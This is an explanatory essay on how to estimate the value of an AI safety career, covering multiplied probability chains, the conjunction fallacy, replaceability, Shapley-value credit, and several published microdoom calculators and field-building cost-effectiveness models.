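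They acknowledged that a framework with ten multiplied probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", and checked their own for missing routes and for probabilities that weren't conditioned on the earlier steps. For instance, they assumed that regulation and war would become more likely if AI were on course to transform the economy. The five kinds of delay together reduce the odds by a factor of less than three, and without them the answer would still be only about 1%, so it would be unfair to attribute the low answer to padding. Whether it is reasonable depends mostly on the 16% for cost and the 40% for learning faster than humans.

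Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a chain of premises to estimate the danger itself. Carlsmith warns that the estimate may depend too much on the number of premises, because people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If so, a long chain of premises will make catastrophe seem less likely than it is, and a long chain from a piece of research to its benefit will make the research seem less useful than it is. Both errors lead people to underestimate the value of safety work.

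Yudkowsky considers the method a bad one, and Kaufman disagrees. Yudkowsky had singled out a post in which Kaufman estimated the chance of success for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on earlier steps succeeding, and that he saw no other likely route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine the success of earlier steps and to update on it.

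Kaufman's general defence of such chains is that businesses use them all the time. A company estimates what share of people will go through each step towards buying its product, and multiplies. Kaufman says the results are fairly good, and much better than guessing the overall rate directly. But a company can count how many of the people who reach each step go on to the next, so its rates are automatically conditional on the earlier steps. Someone estimating the effect of research has to imagine those conditional rates, because nobody can count the research results that have prevented a catastrophe.

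### Alternative routes

The research chain assumes that the result has to reach the important systems through a developer who notices it and decides to use it. Together these two steps have a probability of 0.06. But a government might also require the method, or other researchers might build it into a tool that developers already use. Suppose these two routes have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04, and that all three are independent. The chance that at least one works is

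1 − (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.143

This is slightly less than the sum, 0.15, because sometimes more than one route works and the extra ones add nothing. Adding the probabilities is a good approximation when they are small. With all three routes, the full chain gives about 29 in a million, more than twice the original figure.

Every route to the developers shares the other three steps: the result has to be correct and useful, it has to be one that nobody else was about to find, and the systems have to need it. The chances of those three steps multiply to 200 in a million, so adding routes can't raise the overall chance above that. To do better, a researcher has to improve the chance of one of the shared steps, for example by working on a neglected question.

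Routes can also share a less obvious bottleneck. Suppose a method could reach the important systems by ten routes, each with a 0.06 probability of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 46%. Now suppose that all ten depend on the method being cheap to run, which has a probability of 0.2, and that each route has a 0.3 chance of working if it is. Each route still has an overall probability of 0.06, but the chance that at least one works falls to 19%, and adding more such routes could not raise it above 20%.

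A catastrophe can also happen by more than one route. Carlsmith notes that his premises give a lower bound on the risk from AI systems that seek power, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. Extra routes raise the total risk but can make blocking any one of them less valuable.

Lists of routes can be abused in the same way as lists of obstacles. An enthusiast can name twenty ways a project might help, give each a small probability that is slightly too high, and add them up. The total will look well supported because the list is long, even if every item depends on the same unlikely event.

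### The conjunction fallacy

People who judge a chain of events as a single story tend to make the opposite error. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports experiments in which people repeatedly broke this rule.

In a famous experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. They had to choose the more probable statement: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of them chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

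The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. Even then, 57% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training helped somewhat. On a rating scale, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

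The experiments on forecasts are closer to AI safety. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their estimates averaged 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and their estimates averaged 0.47%. Students likewise put the probability of a Californian earthquake causing a deadly flood at 3.1%, and the probability of a deadly flood anywhere in North America, from any cause, at 2.2%.

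A plausible cause seems to make an outcome easier to believe in, even though specifying the cause narrows the ways the outcome can happen. These experiments show that the answers were inconsistent, but not which answer was wrong. Perhaps the second group of forecasters overestimated the chance of a break in relations, or the first group forgot that an invasion could cause one. Either way, a vivid story is a poor guide to probability. A student who imagines a laboratory adopting her method just before a disaster may find the sequence more convincing than the probabilities of its steps justify.

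So people can err in either direction about the same chain. Those who judge it as a whole tend to overestimate its probability if the story is good, while those who break it into many guessed steps tend to underestimate it. Tversky and Kahneman found that a change of wording reduced the first error. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% did. When they also asked how many of the 100 were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%.

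### Building a chain

These findings suggest some practical rules.

1. Estimate the whole chain directly before splitting it, and keep the figure for comparison.
2. Ask about counts at every step. For the third row of the table the question would be: of 100 results that are correct and useful, and that nobody else would find in time, how many would a leading developer notice? This keeps the earlier steps in view, much as a company's sales figures do.
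3. Use few steps, and try merging neighbours. The table implies that 6 in 100 such results would end up in the systems that matter. Someone who would have said 20 when asked directly has inconsistent inputs and needs to find out which figure is wrong.
4. Write the shared steps once, and combine alternative routes only where they really separate.
5. Give each input a range, and work out the answer for a generally favourable world and a generally unfavourable one as well as for the middle values. Then average the answers according to how likely each world is.

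The answer should also pass the adding-up check from the threshold model. If each of the roughly 600 technical workers in McAleese's count produced five results like the one in the table over a career, and their effects simply added up, they would reduce the risk by 36,000 microdooms, or 3.6 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk would be only 3% with no safety work can't accept that total and has to lower at least one input.

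## Dividing credit and allowing for replacement

The research chain in the previous section accounted for whether somebody else would have found the same result in time. Taking a job requires a similar adjustment, because the employer would usually have hired another applicant. As in the earlier example of a single vacancy, the gain is the difference between the two applicants' work, plus the value of whatever the runner-up does instead. But the runner-up may also displace somebody in their next job.

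### Following a vacancy

Suppose Anna gets a research job at a safety laboratory ahead of Ben. Ben then takes a job at a second organisation, Carla takes a university post, and David leaves the field. If Anna had stayed in her software job, Ben would have got the laboratory job, Carla the job at the second organisation, and David the university post. The table gives invented numbers for the microdooms each person would avert in each job.

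| Job | Anna applies | Anna stays in software |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laboratory | Anna, 10 | Ben, 8 |
| Second organisation | Ben, 6 | Carla, 5 |
| University post | Carla, 3 | David, 2 |
| Outside the field | David, 0 | Anna, 0 |
| Total | 19 | 15 |

Anna's work averts 10 microdooms, but her application adds only 4. Comparing her with Ben alone gives 2, because it leaves out the small improvements at the second organisation and the university. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called the comparison with one replacement the "Simple Analysis". He objected that one replacement leads to a chain of others, which he called the "Iteration Effect".

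The answer depends heavily on where the chain ends. If the second organisation had no other suitable applicant, Ben would fill a post that would otherwise stay empty, and Anna's application would add 8 microdooms averted. If Ben found no safety job, it would add 2. If Anna would otherwise have stayed in software and donated enough to avert 3 microdooms, the 4 in the table falls to 1, and the 2 falls to −1. In that last case, she would do more good by staying in software, even if she were the best applicant for the safety job.

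### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Replaceability was one of the first ideas that 80,000 Hours promoted. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 lives if another surgeon would have performed most of them. The organisation used this to argue for "earning to give", which means taking a better-paid job to donate more. A charity might find someone else to do much the same work, but whoever took a banking job in the donor's place would probably keep the money. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) gave replaceability as one of four reasons to consider a lucrative career over charity work.

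A year later, 80,000 Hours played the idea down in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), where Todd complained that people were using it to excuse harmful jobs and dismiss useful ones. The argument shows only that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If it is half as large, a large benefit or harm is still large. Todd added that employers often can't find anyone else suitable at the same salary. He apologised because the simple version of the argument may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own.

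He analyzed this further in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, where he defined a "replaceability factor" as true impact divided by apparent impact. A surgeon who seems to save 100 lives but really saves 10 has a factor of 10%. He thought the best candidate for a job might easily do twice as much good as the next, in which case allowing for replacement would reduce the estimated impact by at most half. He also pointed out that the two corrections offset each other. If an equally good applicant exists, hiring you frees that person for other work, and if none exists, you are hard to replace.

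His interviewer, Arden Koehler, objected that this fails when useful jobs are scarce. If there are only a hundred and you take the last one, the person you displace has no other useful job to take. Todd agreed that scarcity would make people more replaceable, though the runner-up could still earn and donate. He still thought a correction of perhaps 50% was too small to dwell on, given how uncertain everything else is. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2026, he listed factors for comparing careers and did not include replaceability as a separate one. His list did include personal fit, which he defined as how good you would be at a job compared with other people, and which partly accounts for replaceability.

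Replacement differs from job to job, so it can change how safety jobs rank against each other. A fixed allowance, such as the 30% replacement factor in one 2026 career calculator, misses those differences. Disagreement about the risk itself is much larger than a factor of two, but the level of risk scales the value of every safety job equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

### Applicants and jobs in AI safety

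Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) gives some of the best public figures on the supply of safety researchers. They concern MATS, a fellowship Kidd helped to build, which places about 120 people per cohort with about 100 mentors. The post reports that applications from would-be fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications from would-be mentors by 2.2, while "deployed research talent" was growing by only 1.25. That last rate is close to the 21% annual growth in technical staff in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. If Kidd's rates continued, the number of would-be fellows per deployed researcher would triple in three years.

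Kidd used the figures to argue that the field needs more founders and training programmes. He acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest as a founder and that his claims were less well supported than he would like.

The programme has become harder to enter. According to the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who finished the application). MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes a round with 2,203 applications. The research streams ranked 189 of the applicants, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. If one of the 126 hadn't applied, another ranked applicant would probably have taken the place. Kidd has also written that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options. If that is typical, an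 entry-level applicant is closer to the case where Anna adds 2 than to the one where she adds 8.

But a long queue doesn't mean the people in it are equally good. Kidd's readers disagreed even about the quality of the people MATS accepted. One critic thought the median participant had got worse as the cohorts grew, and that by the end half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. The reply cited rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. Someone who took part in two cohorts, four rounds apart, guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the earlier cohort had more very incompetent people.

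*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for safety work, since few organisations outside the leading AI companies and some academic groups can do difficult alignment work quickly. There could still be a surplus of applicants if most of them are juniors and the shortage is of people who can do hard projects without much supervision. In that case, an experienced researcher would be much harder to replace than a new graduate.

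Founders are a different case because, as one of Kidd's readers observed, the organisation and all its jobs might not exist without them. In the example, David has left the field by the time Anna is working. If a new organisation gave him a job in which he averted 2 microdooms, it would add the full 2, because he would displace nobody. A founder who copies an existing organisation may add much less, because the two would compete for the same grants and staff. Another reader warned against starting "the 5th evals company", meaning one more firm that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

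### Results with several authors

Comparing the world with and without one person gives odd results when several people contribute to the same thing. Suppose two researchers are both needed to produce a result worth 100. If either one were missing, there would be no result, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and their impacts add up to 200. Now suppose either could have produced it alone. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, although together they produced something worth 100.

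Each of these figures is correct for the person it describes. They are just not shares of anything, so nobody should expect them to sum to the total. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a rule for producing shares that do. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and record what each adds on arrival. Then average each person's addition over every possible order. As a formula, person i's share is

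φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of people, S is a group that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the value S could produce on its own. The sum runs over all such groups. The first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which the people who come before i are exactly those in S, and the second is the value i adds to S.

With two people, each arrives first in half the orders. If the result requires both people, the first to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 100, so each person's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. If either person alone is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds 0, so each person's share is again 50.

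Four conditions single out this rule:

- The shares add up to the total.
- People who contribute identically get equal shares.
- Someone who never adds anything gets nothing.
- A person's share of two separate projects together is the sum of their shares in each.

Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) argued from these conditions that the rule measures impact better than the counterfactual does. He suggested that the third condition could be derived from the others, but it can't be, because dividing all the credit equally among everyone would satisfy the other three.

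Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. If each would have done so without the other, then neither had any counterfactual impact, a conclusion that Sempere found hard to accept. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. It also divides blame. If ten people release copies of a dangerous AI model and the first copy does all the damage, each can truthfully say that the damage would have happened anyway, but each one's Shapley share of the blame is a tenth.

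Sempere's hiring example applies to the surplus of applicants. An organisation has a position worth 100, and several equally good applicants have nothing else to do. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, while the organisation's is 100. With only one applicant, the Shapley value splits the credit evenly. With three, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.3; with seven, the figures are 87.5 and 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4 for seven applicants, but those are the figures for six.) So when applicants are plentiful, most of the credit goes to whoever created the job.

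His main argument is that people who each maximise their counterfactual impact can coordinate badly. Suppose twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100, which fails if anyone is missing, or each do a separate project worth 10. The separate projects are better because they are worth 200 in total. But each person's counterfactual impact is 100 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so people maximising it would all choose the joint project. Each person's Shapley value is 5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so people maximising that would choose the better plan.

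### Choosing with the Shapley value

The advantage depends on all twenty people still being free to choose. Suppose nineteen have already committed to the joint project and can't switch. The twentieth would still get a Shapley share of 5 by joining and 10 by leaving, but leaving would destroy a project worth 100 to gain one worth 10. The counterfactual comparison correctly favors joining. It also correctly favors working separately when the other nineteen are busy with their own projects, because one person alone adds nothing to the joint project.

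The same problem can mislead a donor. Suppose $5,000 would pay for either of two projects. The first would save three lives, has no use for a second $5,000, and is 99.9% sure of getting the money from someone else. The second would save one life and has no other possible funder. If both donors pay for the first project, they share credit for three lives, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. A donor who naively maximised Shapley value would therefore choose the first project, and three people would live. Paying for the second would save 3.997 lives in expectation across both projects, almost one more.

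A more careful calculation avoids the mistake by leaving out people whose decisions are already settled. If only one person has yet to decide, that person's Shapley value equals their counterfactual impact. In the comments under *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Toby Ord similarly recommended the Shapley value for cases where the other decisions are still "live".

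That post makes the best case for the Shapley value, with an example about Covid vaccines. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, and one working vaccine is enough. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If every team used the 12.5% to decide whether to start, all three might decide not to, even though at least one should have.

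A commenter replied that 12.5% is right only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. If they might not, each team's counterfactual impact is larger. He also gave an example in which the Shapley value leads to too much effort. Suppose a working vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The net value is 2 with one or two attempts, but 1 with three. Each of the three teams then has a Shapley value of ⅓ after costs, so all three go ahead, although the third attempt costs more than it adds. Vasco Grilo answered that real teams would compare the attempt with other uses of their money. That doesn't solve the problem if the cost of 2 already reflects the value of the best other use.

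For an individual choice, the right measure is expected counterfactual impact, as long as it accounts for how other people will react. Two donors who each assume the other will fund the three-life project can leave it unfunded. People who can plan together should compare the total value of each plan and choose the best one, without needing to calculate anyone's individual impact. The Shapley value is most useful for dividing credit or rewards after a group has produced something, or for giving people an incentive to cooperate when they can't agree on a plan.

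The Shapley value has limits even as a measure of credit. Among identical workers, it equals the average impact per worker, but a student deciding whether to join them needs to know the marginal impact of one more worker, which may be much smaller.

The shares also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state spends $60 million on vaccination, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000 people. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit for the same work falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each.

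### When benefits come all at once

Côté and Steuwer accept that the Shapley value is the right tool in principle for benefits that arrive all at once, but argue that donors rarely have enough information to use it. They illustrate the problem with a farmer who needs to move a rock that takes two people to lift. If she judges workers by what the first one achieves alone, she will conclude that labour is useless and never hire anybody. They call her mistake "myopic marginalism", which means assuming that the next contribution will achieve about as much as the last.

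The farmer can avoid the error because she knows that the job takes two people. The organizers of a campaign against an oppressive custom don't know how many people have to abandon it before everyone else follows. To calculate a Shapley value, they would need to know what groups of every size could achieve, including groups that have never existed. Evidence from other campaigns helps only if those cases are similar enough. Known fixed costs are a much easier problem. A water treatment plant is useless until somebody pays for the whole building, but the price is known.

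Côté and Steuwer consider two replies. The first is that donors should stay with charities that have demonstrated results, since up to 75% of the social programmes in one set of American evaluations had no measurable benefit. They answer that a test that can't detect lumpy benefits gives little reason to think a programme lacks them. The second is that people may reasonably prefer known odds to unknown ones. They accept this, but think nobody is obliged to share that preference. If every donor acted on it, causes such as freedom from oppression would keep losing out to health and income. They conclude that there is often no reliable way to rank the two kinds of charity, and that donors may support either.

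A third reply is that people can assign a probability to each possible tipping point, as in the threshold model, instead of relying on past returns. The objection then applies to these probabilities, which people have to choose with little evidence. Côté and Steuwer concede that unreliable estimates "may reliably favour some programmes over others", which may be enough for choosing between two projects.

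### Funder, recruiter and researcher

Safety work usually involves several organisations, and each has reason to report its own impact. Suppose a training programme recruits a researcher, a foundation pays her salary, and her work averts 12 microdooms. If any of the three had been missing, the work wouldn't have happened. Each can therefore correctly claim a counterfactual impact of 12 microdooms, but the claims add up to 36. The Shapley value divides the 12 equally, so each gets credit for 4.

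The same accounting can leave out costs. If each of the three puts in $100,000 worth of money or time, the foundation will report 12 microdooms for $100,000, although the full cost was $300,000. Another 12 microdooms would require a second researcher and more of the programme's effort, as well as more of the foundation's money. Sempere makes the same point about the claim that saving a life costs $5,000, when it takes a charity, an evaluator, a populariser and a donor. If each spends $5,000, saving another life costs $20,000. The foundation's figure is more accurate when good researchers are already trained and waiting for money, because a further grant then uses nothing else that is scarce.

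Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total benefit. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on malaria nets. The British government would otherwise have spent $500,000 on nets, but instead spends that money on something half as valuable. The total benefit is equivalent to $1.25 million spent on nets. The charity's counterfactual impact is $750,000 and the government's is $250,000, so $250,000 of the benefit is credited to neither.

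Recruiters need to allow for replacement twice, because the recruit might have joined the field anyway and may take a job somebody else would have done. If an adviser persuades Anna to apply for the laboratory job in the table, the field gains 4 microdooms rather than 10. If there was an even chance she would have applied without the advice, the adviser's expected impact is 2 microdooms.

These chances are hard to measure. In 2025, MATS surveyed its former participants, including on how the programme had affected their careers, and received 123 responses. MATS warns that the survey was voluntary and overrepresented engaged and successful alumni, and that their views are not a controlled estimate of the programme's effect. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative, because some of those applicants will have entered the field by another route.

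## Published calculations of what one AI safety career is worth

Since 2015, several people have estimated the value of one AI safety career from the level of risk, the size of the field and sometimes an allowance for what someone else would have done in the same job. Their published figures, and the figures their calculators give with fairly ordinary inputs, range from about 0.02 to nearly 300 microdooms. Most of that range comes from differences in a handful of guesses.

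### What doubling the field would achieve

In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey put a small calculator online. Dewey had no good way to estimate the chance that one person's joining the field would avert a catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt had a rough method. The user answers three questions:

1. How large is the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do?
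2. What share of the bad outcomes would a safety field twice as large avert?
3. How many people will work on safety by the time the dangerous systems arrive?

Call the answers p, r and n. Doubling the field adds n workers, who together avert p × r, so they avert p × r ÷ n each on average. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling averts the same amount, the first of these newcomers does more than the last. Going from n workers to n + 1 is about 1 ÷ (n × ln 2) of a doubling, so the next worker averts

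p × r ÷ (n × ln 2)

which is 1.44 times the average for the doubling. For example, with a 10% risk, a 10% share averted and 5,000 workers (all invented), the next worker averts 2.9 microdooms.

Logarithmic returns are a form of diminishing returns. Growing a field from 100 to 200 workers does as much as growing it from 1,000 to 2,000, so a newcomer to a field of 1,000 adds about a tenth as much as a newcomer to a field of 100.

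One user complained that he was now confused about two questions instead of one. He was told that the new questions are still hard, but that it is easier to sense a reasonable range of answers directly. Cotton-Barratt and Dewey expected the answer to be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. Another user thought that work done now is worth more per person than work done near the end, since some research has to happen in sequence and extra staff can't speed it up. One of the pair guessed that this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

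They also proposed a minimum chance of averting a catastrophe, about 1 in 10 billion, for a safety career to be worth considering. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence on the future, so this is about an equal share of that influence. Someone whose chance looks much lower probably has better ways to use their share. The minimum equals 0.0001 microdooms, and the example above is nearly 30,000 times higher. But the minimum is very low for the people who would use the calculator. Someone able to do safety research could probably have far more than an equal share of influence in other careers too, so exceeding the minimum doesn't show that safety research is their best option.

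### Average impact in place of marginal impact

Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022) is a table with a column for each set of beliefs about AI and the long-term future. Taylor wanted to know how much his own opinions would have to change before a safety career stopped looking valuable. He concluded that he would need to hold a rather specific combination of confident beliefs: that the field will be well staffed but very unlikely to help, and that humanity will very probably go extinct soon anyway.

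His estimates were for a researcher drawn at random from the field, because a few people probably do most of the important work and newcomers don't yet know whether they will be among them. The expected value for such a researcher is the field's mean, which is higher than its median.

A commenter pointed out that Taylor had calculated the average impact per researcher. In the scenarios where safety work mattered, Taylor gave the whole field a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned, then divided by the expected number of researchers. But the field's chance of success with 500 people should be much more than half its chance with 1,000, so later researchers add less than the average. The commenter suggested spreading the probability over doublings of the field's cumulative effort, with each doubling removing some percentage of the remaining risk. He thought the results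 would be a bit smaller than Taylor's if the next doubling reduced the risk by a relative 5 to 10%.

Taylor agreed but added a correction, which assumes that each further worker adds a fixed percentage less than the one before. That percentage depends on how much of the field's effect would remain if half the people left. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI would be misaligned without safety work, and the field has 1,000 people and a 10% chance of averting the disaster. The average is then 20 microdooms per person. If half the people would achieve 70% as much, the last one to join adds 38% of the average, or about 8 microdooms. If half would achieve 90% as much, the last one adds about 1 microdoom.

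A second commenter doubted that anyone could write down such a curve. He argued that one brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving the problem alone, while an organisation built around that researcher might succeed. The returns to extra staff would then increase over some range, which neither Taylor's correction nor a logarithm allows for.

### Bringing a solution forward

Fabien Roger's *The impact you might have working on AI safety*, also from 2022, uses the race described earlier between the arrival dates of a technical solution and a deadly AI system. The main input that depends on the individual worker is how much they speed up progress towards the solution. Roger split this into the share of the field's progress that comes from the worker's organisation and how much the worker speeds up that organisation.

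He assumed by default that one medium-sized safety organisation might account for 5% of progress, because there were around ten of them and would later be more. Each had about ten core researchers, which would suggest a speed-up of 10% from one researcher. He set the default at 1% to account for replacement, since a new researcher is only slightly better than the next-best candidate.

With the default values, the career speeds up the whole field by 0.05%. Over 20 years this brings the solution forward by about 3.7 days. If a deadly system has a 2% chance per year of arriving around then (an invented figure), the career averts 200 microdooms. If 200 people had careers like this and their effects added up, they would reduce the risk by four percentage points.

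One user thought the defaults should be lower. Roger replied that other people had told him they should be higher, and he didn't know what they should be. The result is proportional to each default, so halving both would cut it from 200 microdooms to 50.

Roger called his simplifying assumptions "very strong, and wrong", and was unsure whether better ones would raise or lower the result. He assumed that progress in AI doesn't speed up safety research, although advanced AI might do much of that research. He also treated the problem as either fully solved or unsolved. If partial solutions lower the risk, a worker can help without changing either date.

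### Logarithmic, linear and skewed returns

In 2023 Nikola Jurkovic published three estimates in microdooms, based on a field of 350 people. He called the models extremely naive and assumed that the existential risk from AI was above 20%.

His first model has logarithmic returns. Let N be an ideal size for the field and R the reduction in risk, in absolute terms, that a field of that size would achieve. A field of n people achieves R × ln n ÷ ln N, so the next person adds about

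R ÷ (n × ln N)

Jurkovic set R at 20 percentage points and N at 100,000, which gives

0.20 ÷ (350 × ln 100,000) = 0.20 ÷ (350 × 11.5) ≈ 0.00005

or about 49 microdooms. With the 1,100 workers in McAleese's count for 2025, the same formula gives about 16. With 10,000 it gives 1.7. The ideal size matters much less, because it enters through its logarithm. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the first figure only from 49 to 35.

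The formula is the 2015 one with different inputs. In place of p × r, it uses the risk averted by each doubling, R × ln 2 ÷ ln N, which is 1.2 percentage points with Jurkovic's numbers. His curve also implies that the first 350 people had already lowered the risk by about ten points, half of what 100,000 people would achieve. They averaged 291 microdooms each, nearly six times what the next person adds.

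The second model is linear, so every newcomer contributes equally. If going from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by ten percentage points, each newcomer averts 0.10 ÷ 9,650, or about 10 microdooms.

The third uses a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution often used for incomes. Jurkovic assumed that the existing 350 people lower the risk by ten percentage points in total and that the most productive tenth account for 90% of this. The median worker then averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286. The mean exceeds the 90th-percentile figure of 269 because the 35 most productive people average about 2,600 each.

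The figure of 286 microdooms is an average for people already in the field (0.10 ÷ 350). The Pareto model divides a fixed total among them and doesn't model how that total would change if somebody joined. A newcomer can expect to add 286 only if returns don't diminish at all. Under the logarithmic model, which starts from nearly the same total for the same 350 people, a newcomer adds 49. If both models are right and newcomers' results are as skewed as everyone else's, newcomers add a mean of 49 microdooms and a median of about 5.

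Jurkovic concluded that an additional professional averts at least one microdoom in every model. He valued that at $40 million, counting 8,000 present lives per microdoom and $5,000 per life, roughly what the best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell need to save one. But the inputs guarantee the conclusion, since all three models assume that the field can lower the risk by ten or twenty percentage points. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the entire risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Even if a field of 100,000 would eliminate that risk, the logarithmic formula with 1,100 workers gives only 0.3 microdooms per additional professional.

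### A deliberately sceptical estimate

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to find a lower bound. A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, he was choosing between safety research and starting companies in order to donate the profits. He had found only one earlier attempt, Taylor's, and thought it too optimistic for readers who weren't already convinced. With the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, he built a spreadsheet with inputs that he considered modest:

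| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Relative reduction in risk per doubling of research effort | 5% |
| His research, in years of average productivity | 1.7 |
| The whole field's research, in the same unit | 15,000 |
| Share of his work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities | $4,000 |

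The 1.7 is small because he expected to graduate in 2029 and to have only 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people) made his career irrelevant. Using data on Norwegian academics, he counted each of a beginner's first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher's year, and each of the next two as 0.7.

Most of the 90 billion are people not yet born. He assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation of extinction from some other cause, which gives 165 billion future people. He then halved the number of people at stake because the catastrophe might not be permanent.

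The 2015 formula turns these inputs into a reduction in risk, with research years in place of workers:

0.0075 × 0.05 × 1.7 × 0.3 ÷ (15,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.000000018

That is about 0.02 microdooms. Multiplying by 90 billion gives about 1,650 lives, worth $6.6 million at $4,000 a life. The published figure is $13.6 million, about twice as much. Part of the gap may come from the reduction per doubling, which Hazem gave as 7% in a reply to a reader. His sensitivity tests also seem to fit 7% better than 5%. But using 7% raises the total only to $9.3 million, and the stated inputs don't account for the rest of the gap.

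He then compared the career with donations. If AGI arrives soon and goes well, he reasoned, it will solve global poverty within a few years, so a donation made shortly beforehand will achieve little. He therefore valued a donation to GiveWell's charities at about 74% of its face value. To match $13.6 million, he would have to donate $18.4 million in the middle of his career, or $5.1 million a year. Several readers thought he should have compared research with donations to AI safety, which might achieve as much for much less money. Another said the biggest omission was the chance that safety research does net harm.

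Future generations account for most of this value. If only the 8 billion people alive now are counted, averting 0.018 microdooms saves 147 lives in expectation, worth about $590,000 over the career. After the same adjustment, a moderately successful entrepreneur could match that by donating about $220,000 a year. So someone who accepts the other inputs but cares only about people alive today might reasonably choose the companies.

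In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group cited for the 0.75%, told Hazem that the group's estimate had been 25%. Even the most optimistic member's forecast had been above 0.75%. Hazem had also misdated the group's AGI forecast, which was from January 2023, not January 2026. He didn't know where the 0.75% had come from and thought he had probably failed to check it while using Claude to find sources. He added a notice saying that other numbers were probably wrong too, and that he now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

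The result is proportional to the risk, so replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies it by 33. The rebuilt figure rises from 0.018 to 0.6 microdooms, or from $6.6 million to about $220 million. Despite the mistake, a sceptic could still defend using 0.75%, because it is twice the superforecasters' figure, as long as nobody attributes it to Samotsvety.

### Counting research instead of risk

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, commissioned models of its own and other training programmes. The models measured the programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) and did not estimate the risk. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, starting now. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems resist inputs designed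 to fool them.

The modellers valued a year of a professor's work at ten times a year of a scientist's, and a year of a PhD student's or engineer's work at a tenth of a scientist's. They valued research on trojans (hidden behaviours that somebody plants in a model and can later trigger) at ten times research on adversarial robustness. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs its participants produce over their careers minus the number they would have produced without it.

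*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares three programmes with the alternative of paying a researcher directly:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a major AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
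| One scientist on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

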